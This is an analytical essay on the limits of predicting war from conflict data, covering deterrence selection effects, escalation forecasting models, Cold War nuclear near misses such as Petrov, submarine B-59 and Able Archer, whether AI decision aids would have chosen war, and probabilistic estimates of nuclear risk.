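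Fearon illustrates the pattern with two German decisions. In 1903 Germany was using gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, after its diplomats had concluded that the United States was very unlikely to resist. President Theodore Roosevelt concentrated naval forces in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings, and the dispute went to arbitration, although historians still disagree about whether his threats were credible. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia. According to his assistant, he privately put the chance of Russian intervention at about even. Russia's mobilisation convinced Berlin that Russia would fight, but did not prevent the war. A system that learned from these two cases alone would associate war with believable threats rather than doubtful ones.

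Fearon expects a more believable threat to work better in any given crisis. More believable threats appear to fail more often only when researchers compare crises, because the most believable threats tend to face the most determined opponents. A decision aid that forecasts the effect of a threat has to predict what would happen in the crisis at hand, and relying on the pattern across crises could make that forecast wrong.

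The evidence for Fearon's argument is limited. Lebow and Stein discarded many cases in which the threats were not very credible, and deterrence failed in most of the ten that remained, as Fearon would expect. But ten cases is a small sample, and Lebow and Stein explained the failures differently, arguing that psychological biases lead strongly motivated leaders to ignore warnings. Fearon's earlier paper, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), also linked stronger defender interests before a crisis to failed threats during it.

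A believable threat may also deter some determined states, so the reversal is not inevitable either. If it deterred 10 of the 15 determined challengers in the firm-pledge group, threats would fail in 25% of crises under both pledges and the misleading pattern would disappear.

This selection effect could push a decision aid towards either too little firmness or too much. An aid that learned from the firm-pledge crises might undervalue alliances that keep the peace. If it learned from the loose-pledge crises instead, it might overrate bluffing, and a government that followed its advice against a determined opponent could end up at war. Iakhnis and James see a similar problem with nuclear weapons. States that enter a crisis with a nuclear-armed opponent may be the ones that nuclear weapons do not deter, so studying only crises could miss the weapons' deterrent effect.

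No single correction would remove the bias. Signorino and Tarar (2006) concluded that the chance of war does not rise or fall steadily with many of the factors that influence deterrence, although earlier statistical studies had assumed it did. Fearon advises building the decision to enter a crisis into the theory and testing for its effects directly, but the results then depend on having the right theory of how governments choose.

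### Why escalation is hard to predict

In *Tipping Points*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked why some tense disputes become crises and others do not. They identified four obstacles to answering this with statistics: strategic unpredictability, the incentive to avoid costly conflict, the small number of cases and poor data.

Governments try not to do what their opponents expect, which creates strategic unpredictability. They also choose actions based on the results they anticipate, so statistical estimates of the effect of a blockade, for example, will be biased unless the analyst has correctly modelled how governments make such choices.

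Mediation can hide danger in a similar way. Mediators are more likely to step in when a dispute looks ready to escalate. If a troop build-up prompts a mediator to step in and calm the dispute, the data will link the build-up to a peaceful ending. A model could learn that build-ups are harmless, just as the pneumonia model learned that asthma was.

Because governments want to avoid costly conflict, warning signs that everyone can see are less useful for predicting war. If a rival has clearly become stronger or more determined, a government can offer it better terms instead of fighting. The change then affects the terms of the settlement more than the chance of war. Chen and colleagues compare this to an efficient stock market, where prices already reflect what investors know, so public information is little help in predicting the next move.

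Conflict would then result mainly from things that neither governments nor analysts could observe. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepted that researchers might become good at anticipating crises, but thought they would do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars. That may be too pessimistic, because some leaders benefit from escalation itself or face severe punishment at home if they compromise. Among pairs of states already at risk, Chen and colleagues found that measures of domestic politics helped explain when a crisis began, while measures of rising and declining power mostly did not.

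There are also too few cases. Chen and colleagues had data on 487 international crises from 1918 to 2017, and so many factors could matter that a new crisis may have no close precedent. Older cases may also be poor guides. One study they cite found that the factors most important for explaining war were different before the First World War, between the world wars and after 1945.

The data are poor because governments keep their intentions secret and archives often stay closed for decades, so researchers have to use crude substitutes. Random errors in these measures do limited harm when researchers test whether a factor matters on average, but they make a particular case harder to forecast.

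The ICB dataset dates the start of the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 to 7 June 1995, when Taiwan's leader, Lee Teng-hui, travelled to the United States. According to Chen and colleagues, moderates in Beijing prevailed at first and China only protested publicly. At a meeting in mid-June, the military pressed President Jiang Zemin to take a harder line, and China announced missile tests and exercises about a month after the visit. The coded start date therefore obscures a short period in which China held back.

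### How accurate past forecasts were

Chen and colleagues also reviewed how well earlier models had predicted conflict. Gleditsch and Ward's 2013 model forecast disputes between states from contentious issues such as territorial claims. Of the 125 cases in which it gave a dispute a high probability, 44 (35%) led to one. Blair and Sambanis's 2020 model forecast civil wars from events that might signal escalation. Of the 30 cases it rated as high-risk, 13 (43%) led to civil war.

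Forecasters could still use these models to identify dangerous situations, but they were much less able to tell which of those situations would end in war. In Blair and Sambanis's results, war broke out in 13 of the 30 high-risk cases (43%) and in only 2 of the 134 others (1.5%). The risk of war was therefore about 29 times as great in the high-risk cases, even though most of the alarms were false.

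Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own machine-learning model, which covered pairs of states month by month from 1995 to 2017. It flagged 87 of more than a million monthly observations. A crisis began in 42 of those 87 and in none of the unflagged observations. This result overstates the model's predictive accuracy, because they tested it on the data they had used to build it. It did worse on later years held back for testing. Two of its three strongest predictors also measured how often each state was involved in crises over the whole period, which appears to include crises that had not yet happened at the time of the forecast.

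These figures describe models published between 2013 and 2022. The best forecasting systems of 2026 may be considerably more accurate, but accuracy alone would not explain why the remaining high-risk cases stayed peaceful.

### Model error, restraint or chance

In 81 of Gleditsch and Ward's 125 high-risk cases, no dispute followed. The model may have rated some harmless situations as dangerous. In other cases the danger may have been real, but leaders or mediators defused it. The rest may have passed without a dispute by chance. If each of the 125 cases had a 35% chance of a dispute, we would expect about 81 to pass without one, even if the model had estimated the risk perfectly.

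The count of disputes fits all of these explanations. Suppose that leaders completely defuse the same share of high-risk cases at every level of danger. The observed rate is then the share of cases they leave alone multiplied by the risk in those cases.

| Cases that leaders defuse | Risk of a dispute in the other cases | Observed rate of disputes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| Half | 70% | 35% |
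| 65% | 100% | 35% |

If a decision aid's forecasts reassured leaders so much that they stopped defusing dangerous situations, the rate of disputes would stay at 35% in the first row, double in the second and reach 100% in the third.

Comparing the forecasts with the observed rate would not show whether they estimate the danger correctly. A forecast of 35% would be accurate on average in all three rows. A forecast of 70% might either exaggerate the danger or correctly estimate what would happen without restraint.

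Archives can sometimes help, and Chen and colleagues recommend combining historical case studies with statistics. But researchers can still disagree about how to interpret a case, as they have over deterrence. Lebow and Stein excluded the 1911 crisis over Morocco from the deterrence cases because they believed Germany had never seriously considered attacking France, and they thought Iraq's 1961 threat to Kuwait was probably a bluff. Fearon replied that a protector's threat can prevent concessions as well as attacks. Without that threat, the weaker side might have conceded so much that the challenger had no need to attack.

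### Options that leaders considered and rejected

Restraint would be easier to study if datasets recorded the options that leaders discussed and dropped. The most detailed attempt to code crises event by event does not do this directly. In *Introducing ICBe*, Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2022) turned ICB's narrative summaries of 471 crises into 18,783 coded events. Their coders marked whether each sentence described a thought, a statement or an action.

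Conflict datasets rarely record thoughts. The codes for them cover wishes, fears, aims, discoveries and judgements of victory or defeat, but there is no code for a leader considering an option and deciding against it. The code for "reject" is for spoken reactions, such as rejecting another state's demand. If a summary described ministers who discussed an air strike and abandoned the idea, a coder might record their aim or their fear, but could not code the strike as an option they had declined.

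The summaries contain some information about declined options. In a 2024 supplement to *Introducing ICBe*, Douglass, Scherer and colleagues list the most common verbs in the summaries. "Consider", in the sense of weighing something carefully, appears 39 times, in at most about one summary in twelve, while "invade" appears 85 times. The counts are rough, because software assigned the meanings and writers can describe deliberation in other words. Still, they suggest that a new code for declined options would find some cases and miss many more.

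*What is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) used human and machine coding of 475 crises to estimate whether each type of action tends to lengthen or shorten a crisis. It found support for neither of the classic views, that firmness prevents escalation or that it provokes a spiral of retaliation. This method measures escalation more directly than a list of wars does, but it covers only actions that leaders chose. It also relies on the length of a crisis, which can be short because one side won a quick war.

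### Collecting near crises

The near-crisis dataset fills a different gap by recording tense periods that never became crises. Iakhnis and James compared their 86 near crises with 470 full crises. Violence triggered 22% of the near crises but almost half of the full crises, and 64% of the near crises involved only one or two states, compared with 20% of the full crises.

Comparing near crises with crises can also correct conclusions that researchers drew from crises alone. With other factors held at typical values, a crisis in the Middle East has an estimated 8.1% chance of becoming a full-scale war, about twice the 3.9% for a crisis elsewhere. But the region accounts for 17% of near crises and 15% of crises, so there is no sign that its disputes are more likely to become crises. A researcher who studied only crises might infer that disputes there are more likely to escalate at every stage.

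One published comparison needs correcting before anyone relies on it. Iakhnis and James report, with some surprise, that neighbouring states account for only 20% of crises but 38% of near crises. But their table lists 321 of the 470 crises, or 68%, as being between neighbours. Either the counts or the percentages are in the wrong rows, and if the counts are right, the reported finding is backwards.

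The dataset leaves out near crises that escalated, so researchers cannot use it to follow a group of near crises and see which ones became crises. Iakhnis and James planned to add the tense periods that came before known crises, and to look harder for cases in Africa, where thin press coverage made omissions most likely. In *Understanding Near Crises and Escalation in World Politics*, Lobell, James and colleagues (2025) examine why some near crises escalate and others do not, and extend the near-crisis concept to disputes with violent non-state groups.

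Even a complete list of near crises would reveal little about the options leaders declined in the most dangerous confrontations, because the definition of a near crisis excludes them. The definition can also produce odd results for brief nuclear alarms. For example, the dataset counts the Black Brant rocket scare of January 1995 among its 86 near crises, which ranks it below a crisis.

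## What do nuclear near misses show about human restraint?

Conflict datasets contain few cases in which someone declined an option that might have led to nuclear war. The best evidence comes from near misses, incidents that could have led to nuclear use but did not. Popular accounts usually credit one person who doubted a warning or rejected the prevailing advice. If those accounts are right, the peaceful ending depended on that person and is poor evidence that the risk was low. If other safeguards would have prevented nuclear use anyway, the ending is better evidence of safety, at least while those safeguards remain in place.

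Four Cold War cases differ widely in how much still had to go wrong.

| Case | Declined option | Who declined it | What nuclear use would still have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, October 1962 | Air strikes on Soviet missile sites | President John F. Kennedy | Soviet forces answer the strikes with nuclear weapons |
| Submarine B-59, 27 October 1962 | Firing a nuclear torpedo | Captain Valentin Savitsky, probably calmed by Vasily Arkhipov | The torpedo crew receives the order and obeys it |
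| Soviet false alarm, 26 September 1983 | Reporting the alarm as real | Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov | Three higher command centres and the country's leaders accept the alarm, then depart from their plan to wait for nuclear explosions |
| Able Archer exercise, November 1983 | Raising the alert level of American forces | Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, as an adviser | Moscow mistakes the alert for an attack and strikes first |

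### Kennedy and the air strikes

In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. US officials regarded the Western Hemisphere as closed to hostile powers, and doctrine favoured destroying the missiles before they became operational. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst, writes in Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* that almost all of President Kennedy's advisers, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended conventional air strikes. This is more accurate for the first discussions than for the later ones, as the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and several others came to support a blockade.

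Kennedy chose a naval "quarantine" to keep further weapons from reaching Cuba. Through private channels he also offered to remove American missiles from Turkey and promised not to invade Cuba. O'Hanlon traces this caution to Kennedy's combat experience in the Second World War and to the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by CIA-backed exiles in 1961. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at "between 1 in 3 and even", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018).

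He did not know how dangerous the strikes might have been. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) recounts that Soviet nuclear warheads had reached Cuba on 4 October and that American intelligence never detected them while they were there. Some were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have used against an invasion force or the American base at Guantánamo Bay.

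Air strikes would not have led automatically to nuclear use. Nikolai Beloborodov, who commanded the Soviet nuclear arsenal in Cuba, said that using tactical weapons would be "the beginning of the end" and that only madmen could start a nuclear war. His attitude is some evidence that Soviet officers would also have held back, though it can't show what they would have done under bombardment. Moscow kept central control of its nuclear weapons, but the weapons did not yet have devices that physically blocked unauthorised use (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

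The quarantine was also risky. To enforce it, the US Navy hunted Soviet submarines near Cuba and dropped small explosive charges to signal them to surface. Kennedy and his advisers discussed this procedure in advance, but they didn't know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

### How close did submarine B-59 come to firing?

Four Soviet diesel submarines had left their base near Murmansk on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. Their captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012). The State Department sent the surfacing signals to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the captains later said they never received the message. The boats were not built for tropical waters, and one submariner's diary describes extreme heat, skin rashes, a shortage of fresh water and men losing 30–40% of their weight.

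On 27 October, American ships and aircraft forced B-59 to surface. Accounts of how Savitsky reacted conflict. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, by the journalist Mozgovoi (2002), gives the version told by Vadim Orlov, who ran the boat's radio-intercept unit. Orlov said that Savitsky lost his temper while the submarine was still submerged, shouting that they would "blast them now" and die without disgracing the navy. According to Orlov, Savitsky then controlled himself, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and happened to be travelling on B-59.

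Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, published by the National Security Archive (2022), American planes and searchlights convinced Savitsky that war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get down from the conning tower because a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

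Both accounts differ from the popular story in which three officers voted and Arkhipov alone refused. Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw the exchange on the conning tower, and Ketov was not on the submarine. Arkhipov was there, but his only known public account, from 1997, is evasive. He described planes 20–30 metres overhead and more than 300 shells fired near the submarine. He also said a commander might instinctively have dived and assumed he was at war. But he left out his own role and used the word "nuclear" only to refer to a newspaper headline.

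The written record does little to settle what happened on B-59. The submarine commanders' draft report of December 1962 does not mention any such incident. The National Security Archive infers that they meant to keep it secret, which is plausible, but they might also have left it out because the event was much less dramatic. Sergey Radchenko, a historian of the Cold War, said in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024) that the evidence for Arkhipov's intervention was not particularly convincing. He had hoped that Russian documents declassified in 2022 would clarify the story but found nothing about it, which he acknowledged proves nothing either way. The release, in the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, consisted of just over 30 documents, and a submarine report may still be in a closed archive.

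Several crew members' recollections support the claim that Savitsky, the captain, called for the torpedo. It is much less certain that Arkhipov alone stopped him. In Ketov's version, a blocked stairway delayed the order, and in Orlov's, Savitsky regained his self-control. If the order had gone through, few barriers would have remained, because the crew already had custody of the weapon and no technical lock prevented its use.

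### What authority did Petrov have?

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet satellite command centre south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, enough for a "missile attack" warning. The crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but the operators watching the satellite pictures could not see any missiles. Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

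He gave several reasons. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in a tense year, and he expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was also new and had produced false alarms before. An investigation later found that its software had misinterpreted signals in difficult lighting conditions. According to Podvig, the system's designers had been especially proud that computers made the assessment instead of people.

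Petrov could not have launched anything. He declined to confirm a warning that Podvig believes the computer had already sent automatically to the General Staff. Above Petrov were the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig thinks that even if all of them had believed the alarm, the country's leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command. This command connected the channels that could carry a launch order, but did not order a launch. In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order without this preliminary command.

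The leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig argues that in the late 1960s the Soviet Union had considered and rejected a policy of launching as soon as its sensors detected an attack, partly because its radars could not give enough warning. Many popular accounts assume that it had such a policy. Planners relied on having enough missiles left after an attack to retaliate. In the early 1980s they were moving towards launching during an attack, but that also required confirmed explosions. Since no American missiles were in the air, there would have been no explosions to confirm.

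Some Russian critics go further. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) cites a retired general, Vasily Lata, who said that the satellites were still in trial operation and not connected to the decision-making system. It argues that evaluating the alarm was not part of Petrov's job, and points out that he gave conflicting accounts in interviews of whether he could use information from the operators watching the screens. But Podvig dates the system's formal acceptance into service to December 1982 and finds no reason to doubt Petrov's basic account.

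Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, saw more danger than Podvig does and thought a confirmed warning might have persuaded Soviet leaders to attack first. That would have broken with the procedure Podvig describes, but it cannot be ruled out, because leaders do not always follow their own plans. Podvig conceded in an essay for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Petrov did not know either, so his judgement deserves credit even if confirming the alarm would not have led to war.

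### Perroots and the alarm over Able Archer

Six weeks later, NATO held Able Archer, an annual command exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise included new message formats and aircraft taxiing with realistic dummy warheads. Soviet forces responded in ways they never had to earlier exercises. The commander of the Soviet 4th Air Army ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, and crews loaded real bombs onto several combat planes, according to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), published when the United States declassified the information.

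American intelligence noticed unusual activity, and standard practice would have allowed a matching increase in readiness. Perroots, the senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against it. O'Hanlon portrays him as a savvy general who realised what was happening. Perroots's own recollection, quoted in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, is more modest. He said they would watch the situation carefully but had "insufficient evidence to justify increasing our real alert posture".

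Perroots became alarmed only years later, when he learned what Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, had reported. Gordievsky had described an urgent KGB telegram from 8 or 9 November and concluded that Moscow feared the Americans might have begun a countdown to war. Perroots had made a cautious decision without knowing why caution might be so important. Had he known more about the Soviet bombers, he might have given the same advice or decided that NATO had to protect itself.

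Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. In 1990 an American presidential advisory board, drawing on about 100 interviews, concluded that the Soviets had been genuinely worried and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". The board wrote before historians could use Soviet and East European archives. The available records of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main committee, do not mention Able Archer. Several senior officials later denied knowing of any plan to strike first. The military strategist Andrian Danilevich remembered a frightening period, but said the General Staff never felt an attack was imminent.

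These denials do not settle the question. Some Politburo records remain closed, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was in hospital, where aides may have held discussions without keeping minutes. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev could not recall Able Archer but remembered the larger NATO exercises around it as dangerous, so some witnesses may have known it by another name. The evidence that Moscow was about to attack is weak, but there is much stronger evidence of an unusual alert among forces in Eastern Europe, where a local commander's mistake could have made matters worse.

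The exercise ended on schedule on 11 November. The White House did not recognise the crisis until it was over, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. President Ronald Reagan therefore cannot have kept the peace that week by deciding against a nuclear alert.

### Alarms without a hero

Less famous alarms provide a check on these stories. Podvig describes one from January 1978, when a Communist Party official visited a radar station in the Soviet Far East. To impress him, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. A similar error followed in March 1979, and neither alarm led anyone to begin the launch procedure.

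In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Officers at all but one recognised it as a mistake. Their judgement was a widely shared professional habit rather than one person's inspiration. Officers at the remaining centre followed the order and put their unit on alert, so it helped that the order only raised readiness.

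False alarms in the United States in June 1980, which Podvig reconstructed for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023), show that procedures can also prolong a mistake. At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two incoming missiles and then 200. Satellites and radars detected nothing, but two minutes later the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

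False numbers had also appeared at the Pentagon by 2.39, when an officer there called a warning conference. A later Senate report found that all the command posts were convinced the data were wrong. Yet at 2.49 the officer raised the conference to a higher level, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alarm ended after more than half an hour. When the fault recurred on 6 June, Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again, although technicians had been trying to reproduce the error.

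A 47-cent computer chip had caused both alarms by inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Engineers had designed those constant messages to test the communication lines, so a check on the system had created a new way for it to fail. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the best-known study of nuclear accidents, warned that safeguards add complexity and can combine in ways their designers did not foresee, and that organisations tend to explain away their own near misses.

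An official memo, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, gives some support to that last point. In it, a week after the first alarm, Bartholomew told the secretary of state that each incident had lasted about three minutes. He saw no serious risk of a mistaken launch, because the computer worked only as a "burglar alarm" and had no direct role in decisions to retaliate. He was probably right about that risk, since the president had not joined any conference. But the alerts in Podvig's timeline lasted far longer than three minutes. Bomber command took 33 minutes to end its alert on 3 June and 17 minutes on 6 June.

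Sensors can also contribute to restraint. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four incidents and credits early-warning satellites with settling three of them, because the satellites showed no sign of an attack. Such cases are probably less likely to be retold than stories about people. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* tells Petrov's story in a series called "Heroes and Hiccups". The same series includes President Boris Yeltsin reaching for the nuclear briefcase after a Norwegian research rocket triggered an alarm in 1995. Yeltsin claimed to have used the briefcase, but Podvig thinks he probably did not, and cites evidence that officials demonstrated it to him the next day.

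The archives can have a similar bias. According to the historian Vojtech Mastny, East German intelligence officers shredded many files in 1989 but kept those that showed their competence or could make them look like peacemakers. A system that learns mainly from famous near misses will have too many examples of one person preventing disaster, too few of a routine check working, and hardly any of a colleague or a locked system quietly preventing harm after someone panicked. This selection also affects estimates of the probability of war that are based on near misses.

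### Judgement, safeguards, deterrence or luck

A 2014 Chatham House report, which the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas co-wrote, argued that deterrence is not the only plausible explanation for the absence of nuclear war. It credited individual decisions, often made against protocol and political guidance, with preventing nuclear use several times. The four cases only partly fit that description. Kennedy had the authority to overrule his advisers, Perroots gave advice as his job required, and Arkhipov did not mutiny. Petrov may have gone beyond his duties, but he still reported to his superiors.

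Individual judgement can also increase the danger. Savitsky and Arkhipov served on the same boat and faced the same planes, but apparently reacted in opposite ways. Pauly and McDermott examined how such differences affect nuclear brinkmanship, which means raising a shared risk of disaster to make an opponent give way. Earlier theorists, following the economist Thomas Schelling, tended to assume that brinkmanship works only if events can escape the leaders' control. Pauly and McDermott argue that people still have to decide what to do after an accident, and that anger, fear or a desire for revenge makes their decisions hard to predict.

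The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 involved three sources of risk: accidents, loss of self-control, and leaders' limited control over their subordinates. An American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace by accident. A captain may have lost his self-control. Soviet forces in Cuba shot down another U-2 without Moscow's permission. Kennedy could have bombed the missile battery in response but chose to wait. The outcome of a crisis can therefore depend on leaders' decisions as well as on chance.

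In a roundtable on *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist Joshua Rovner raised the possibility that brinkmanship threats neither win concessions nor cause escalation. Pauly and McDermott replied that the overall effect of these threats is still unclear, and that luck may have mattered more than people like to admit.

Petrov's alarm was probably less dangerous than its reputation suggests, and organisational safeguards best explain why. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, reviewed the known close calls in 2017 and attributed the absence of nuclear use since 1945 to human prudence and effective control of the weapons, with no need to appeal to luck. The forgotten Soviet alarms support his view. B-59 is harder to explain this way, because the submarine was out of contact with Moscow and the main safeguard on its nuclear weapon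 was an oral instruction to a captain who may have believed he was at war.

Deterrence probably contributed to several of these outcomes. It gave Kennedy a reason to avoid the strikes. It also informed Petrov's reasoning, since an attack with five missiles would have provoked Soviet retaliation without destroying the weapons needed for it. Soviet commanders could wait because they expected enough of their missiles to survive an attack, so they were not under pressure to use them or lose them. But deterrence depends on the belief that war can still be avoided, and a captain who thinks it has started and expects to die has little left to fear from retaliation.

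Pelopidas uses "luck" for outcomes that did not depend on anyone's control of the weapons, or that occurred despite a failure of control. In this sense, a blocked stairway on B-59 would be luck, and so would Arkhipov's presence on that boat rather than another. The term is useful if it identifies such events, but it explains little if it only means that things turned out well. Sceptics can reasonably ask which safeguard failed and what would have happened next. Pelopidas's defenders can reply that secrecy often prevents anyone from answering, and that a lack of evidence is not proof of control.

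More than one of these explanations can apply to a case, and the mix varies between cases. This matters because a decision aid would affect each source of restraint differently. Replacing an adviser such as Perroots with software might remove his judgement but leave his commanders free to reject the advice. Giving the same software to every level of command could do more damage, because the three centres above a future Petrov would no longer be independent checks if they all relied on the same faulty assessment.

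### Would an AI trained on Cold War doctrine have chosen war?

O'Hanlon imagines what would have happened in the Cuban crisis, Petrov's alarm and Able Archer if governments had let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He supposes that developers had trained the system on the ideas, doctrines and procedures of the time, perhaps with invented scenarios that reflected conventional wisdom. He argues that such a system might have started a nuclear war in all three cases. He supports the 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the power to make that decision.

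Cuba is his most persuasive example. No sensor could prove that the island had no nuclear warheads, so a system might have recommended destroying the missiles as a precaution, before anyone could use them. A system that imitated the Joint Chiefs' advice would have recommended air strikes. But McNamara was arguing for a blockade at the time, so the recommendation would have depended on whose advice the developers included. The system would also have had no data on the undetected warheads. Better analysis could have identified the possibility that they were there, but Kennedy made his decision without knowing about them.

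O'Hanlon's account of Petrov is weaker because it relies on a doctrine of immediate retaliation that, according to Podvig, the Soviet Union did not have. A system trained on the actual procedures would have learned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating. Petrov's argument that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles was familiar strategic reasoning, so the system could have learned that too. Still, an automated system made the original mistake, and people looking at different evidence corrected it. The case supports O'Hanlon's distrust of machine warnings better than his prediction that an AI would have launched missiles.

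He thinks an AI would probably have recommended at least an American nuclear alert during Able Archer. That seems plausible, since military procedures often call for matching an opponent's readiness. But an alert is several decisions away from war, so this example does not establish his broader claim. A system that required strong evidence might also have given the same advice as Perroots, for much the same reason.

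On B-59, however, which O'Hanlon does not include in his test, a machine might have shown more restraint than Savitsky. The captains' oral instructions allowed them to fire if the Americans holed the hull, and there is no account of this happening. A machine that applied that rule literally, with an accurate sensor on the hull, would not have fired, whereas Savitsky nearly did, if Orlov and Ketov are right. But a rule that also allowed the torpedo's use in war would have required the machine to decide whether war had begun, and it might have mistaken searchlights and gunfire for an attack, as Savitsky did.

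O'Hanlon concedes that a very good AI might have advised restraint, perhaps better than some people would have, and that AI could serve as a check on human thinking. He also warns against assuming that humans will always show restraint. His argument is therefore strongest against giving one machine the final decision, and it is compatible with using software that warns a commander against acting too quickly.

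His imagined AI also differs from current language models, which are trained on far more than the doctrine of one period. Their training data almost certainly include many retellings of Petrov's story, so a model that dismisses a warning of five missiles in a scenario set in 1983 may simply recognise the episode. Its answer would be weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar warning of fifty missiles, or a warning that was real.

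## Can near misses be turned into a probability of war?

Historians disagree about how close Petrov's alarm or submarine B-59 came to causing war. Some risk analysts have tried to calculate a probability anyway, because governments must decide how much effort to put into preventing nuclear war and whether a change to a warning system would make it more likely. The simplest calculation uses only the fact that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and ignores near misses.

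### What 80 years without nuclear war can prove

Suppose that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. If the annual risk is p, the chance of n years without a nuclear war is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p that would make this chance just 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 80 years without nuclear war, the upper bound on the risk is about 3.7% a year. With any higher annual risk, the chance of going that long without a nuclear war would have been less than 1 in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of years gives nearly the same bound. This does not mean that the risk is 3.7%, or that we can be 95% sure it is lower.

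| Constant annual risk | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one nuclear war in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1% |
| 1% | 45% | 10% |
| 2% | 20% | 18% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 31% |

Eighty years without nuclear war would be only about twice as likely with an annual risk of 0.1% as with an annual risk of 1%, so the record does little to show which of the two is closer to the truth.

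The assumption of constant risk is also doubtful. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) points out that the danger rises and falls with international tension, so an average over past decades may be a poor guide to any particular year. Most of those years contained nothing like the Cuban missile crisis. We have only one case from which to estimate how often such a crisis leads to nuclear war, and the same formula then gives an upper bound of 95%.

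The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) addresses the similar conditional question of how to keep a conventional war between two nuclear-armed states from becoming nuclear. The Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999 both stayed conventional, but two cases would lower the bound only to 78%.

### Multiplying the barriers

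Engineers face a similar problem with reactor meltdowns and spacecraft failures, which are too rare for their probability to be estimated from past cases. They divide the accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman argues that this method can estimate the probability of a nuclear war that has never happened, although he acknowledges that applying it to deterrence is difficult.

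Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has long studied nuclear risk, built a simple model of this kind in 2008. It describes a crisis like the Cuban one:

annual risk = rate of initiating events × P(crisis | event) × P(nuclear use | crisis) × P(full-scale war | nuclear use)

Hellman counted three initiating events in about 50 years, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three became a crisis. There are no historical data for the last two steps, so he assumed that each had a probability between 10% and 50%. Multiplying the four numbers gives an annual risk between 0.02% and 0.5%. The 25-fold range comes entirely from the two assumed probabilities. Baum and colleagues add that he should have used ranges for the first two steps as well, because with slightly different luck there might have been one initiating event or five. Hellman now prefers a simpler method for a first estimate of the risk, and recommends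 detailed modelling mainly for finding ways to reduce it.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a different danger, that the United States or Russia will mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch its missiles in response. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Analysts multiply the probabilities of failures that must coincide, and add the rates of routes that could each cause the accident alone.

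The tree follows American warning procedures. A signal from one type of sensor leads to a first conference of officers, and a matching signal from another type leads to a second. If the officers have high confidence in the warning, the president joins a third conference and must decide whether to launch. In the model, a first-level alarm can also reach the president during a crisis if nobody can explain it in time.

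| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First-level alarms | 43 to 255 a year | American figures for 1977–83 |
| Second-level alarms | 0 or 2 a year | American figures for 1977–83 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | Most likely 2% a year, at most 6% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that leaders launch after a top-level false alarm in calm times | 33% on average | One case, in which Russia did not launch |
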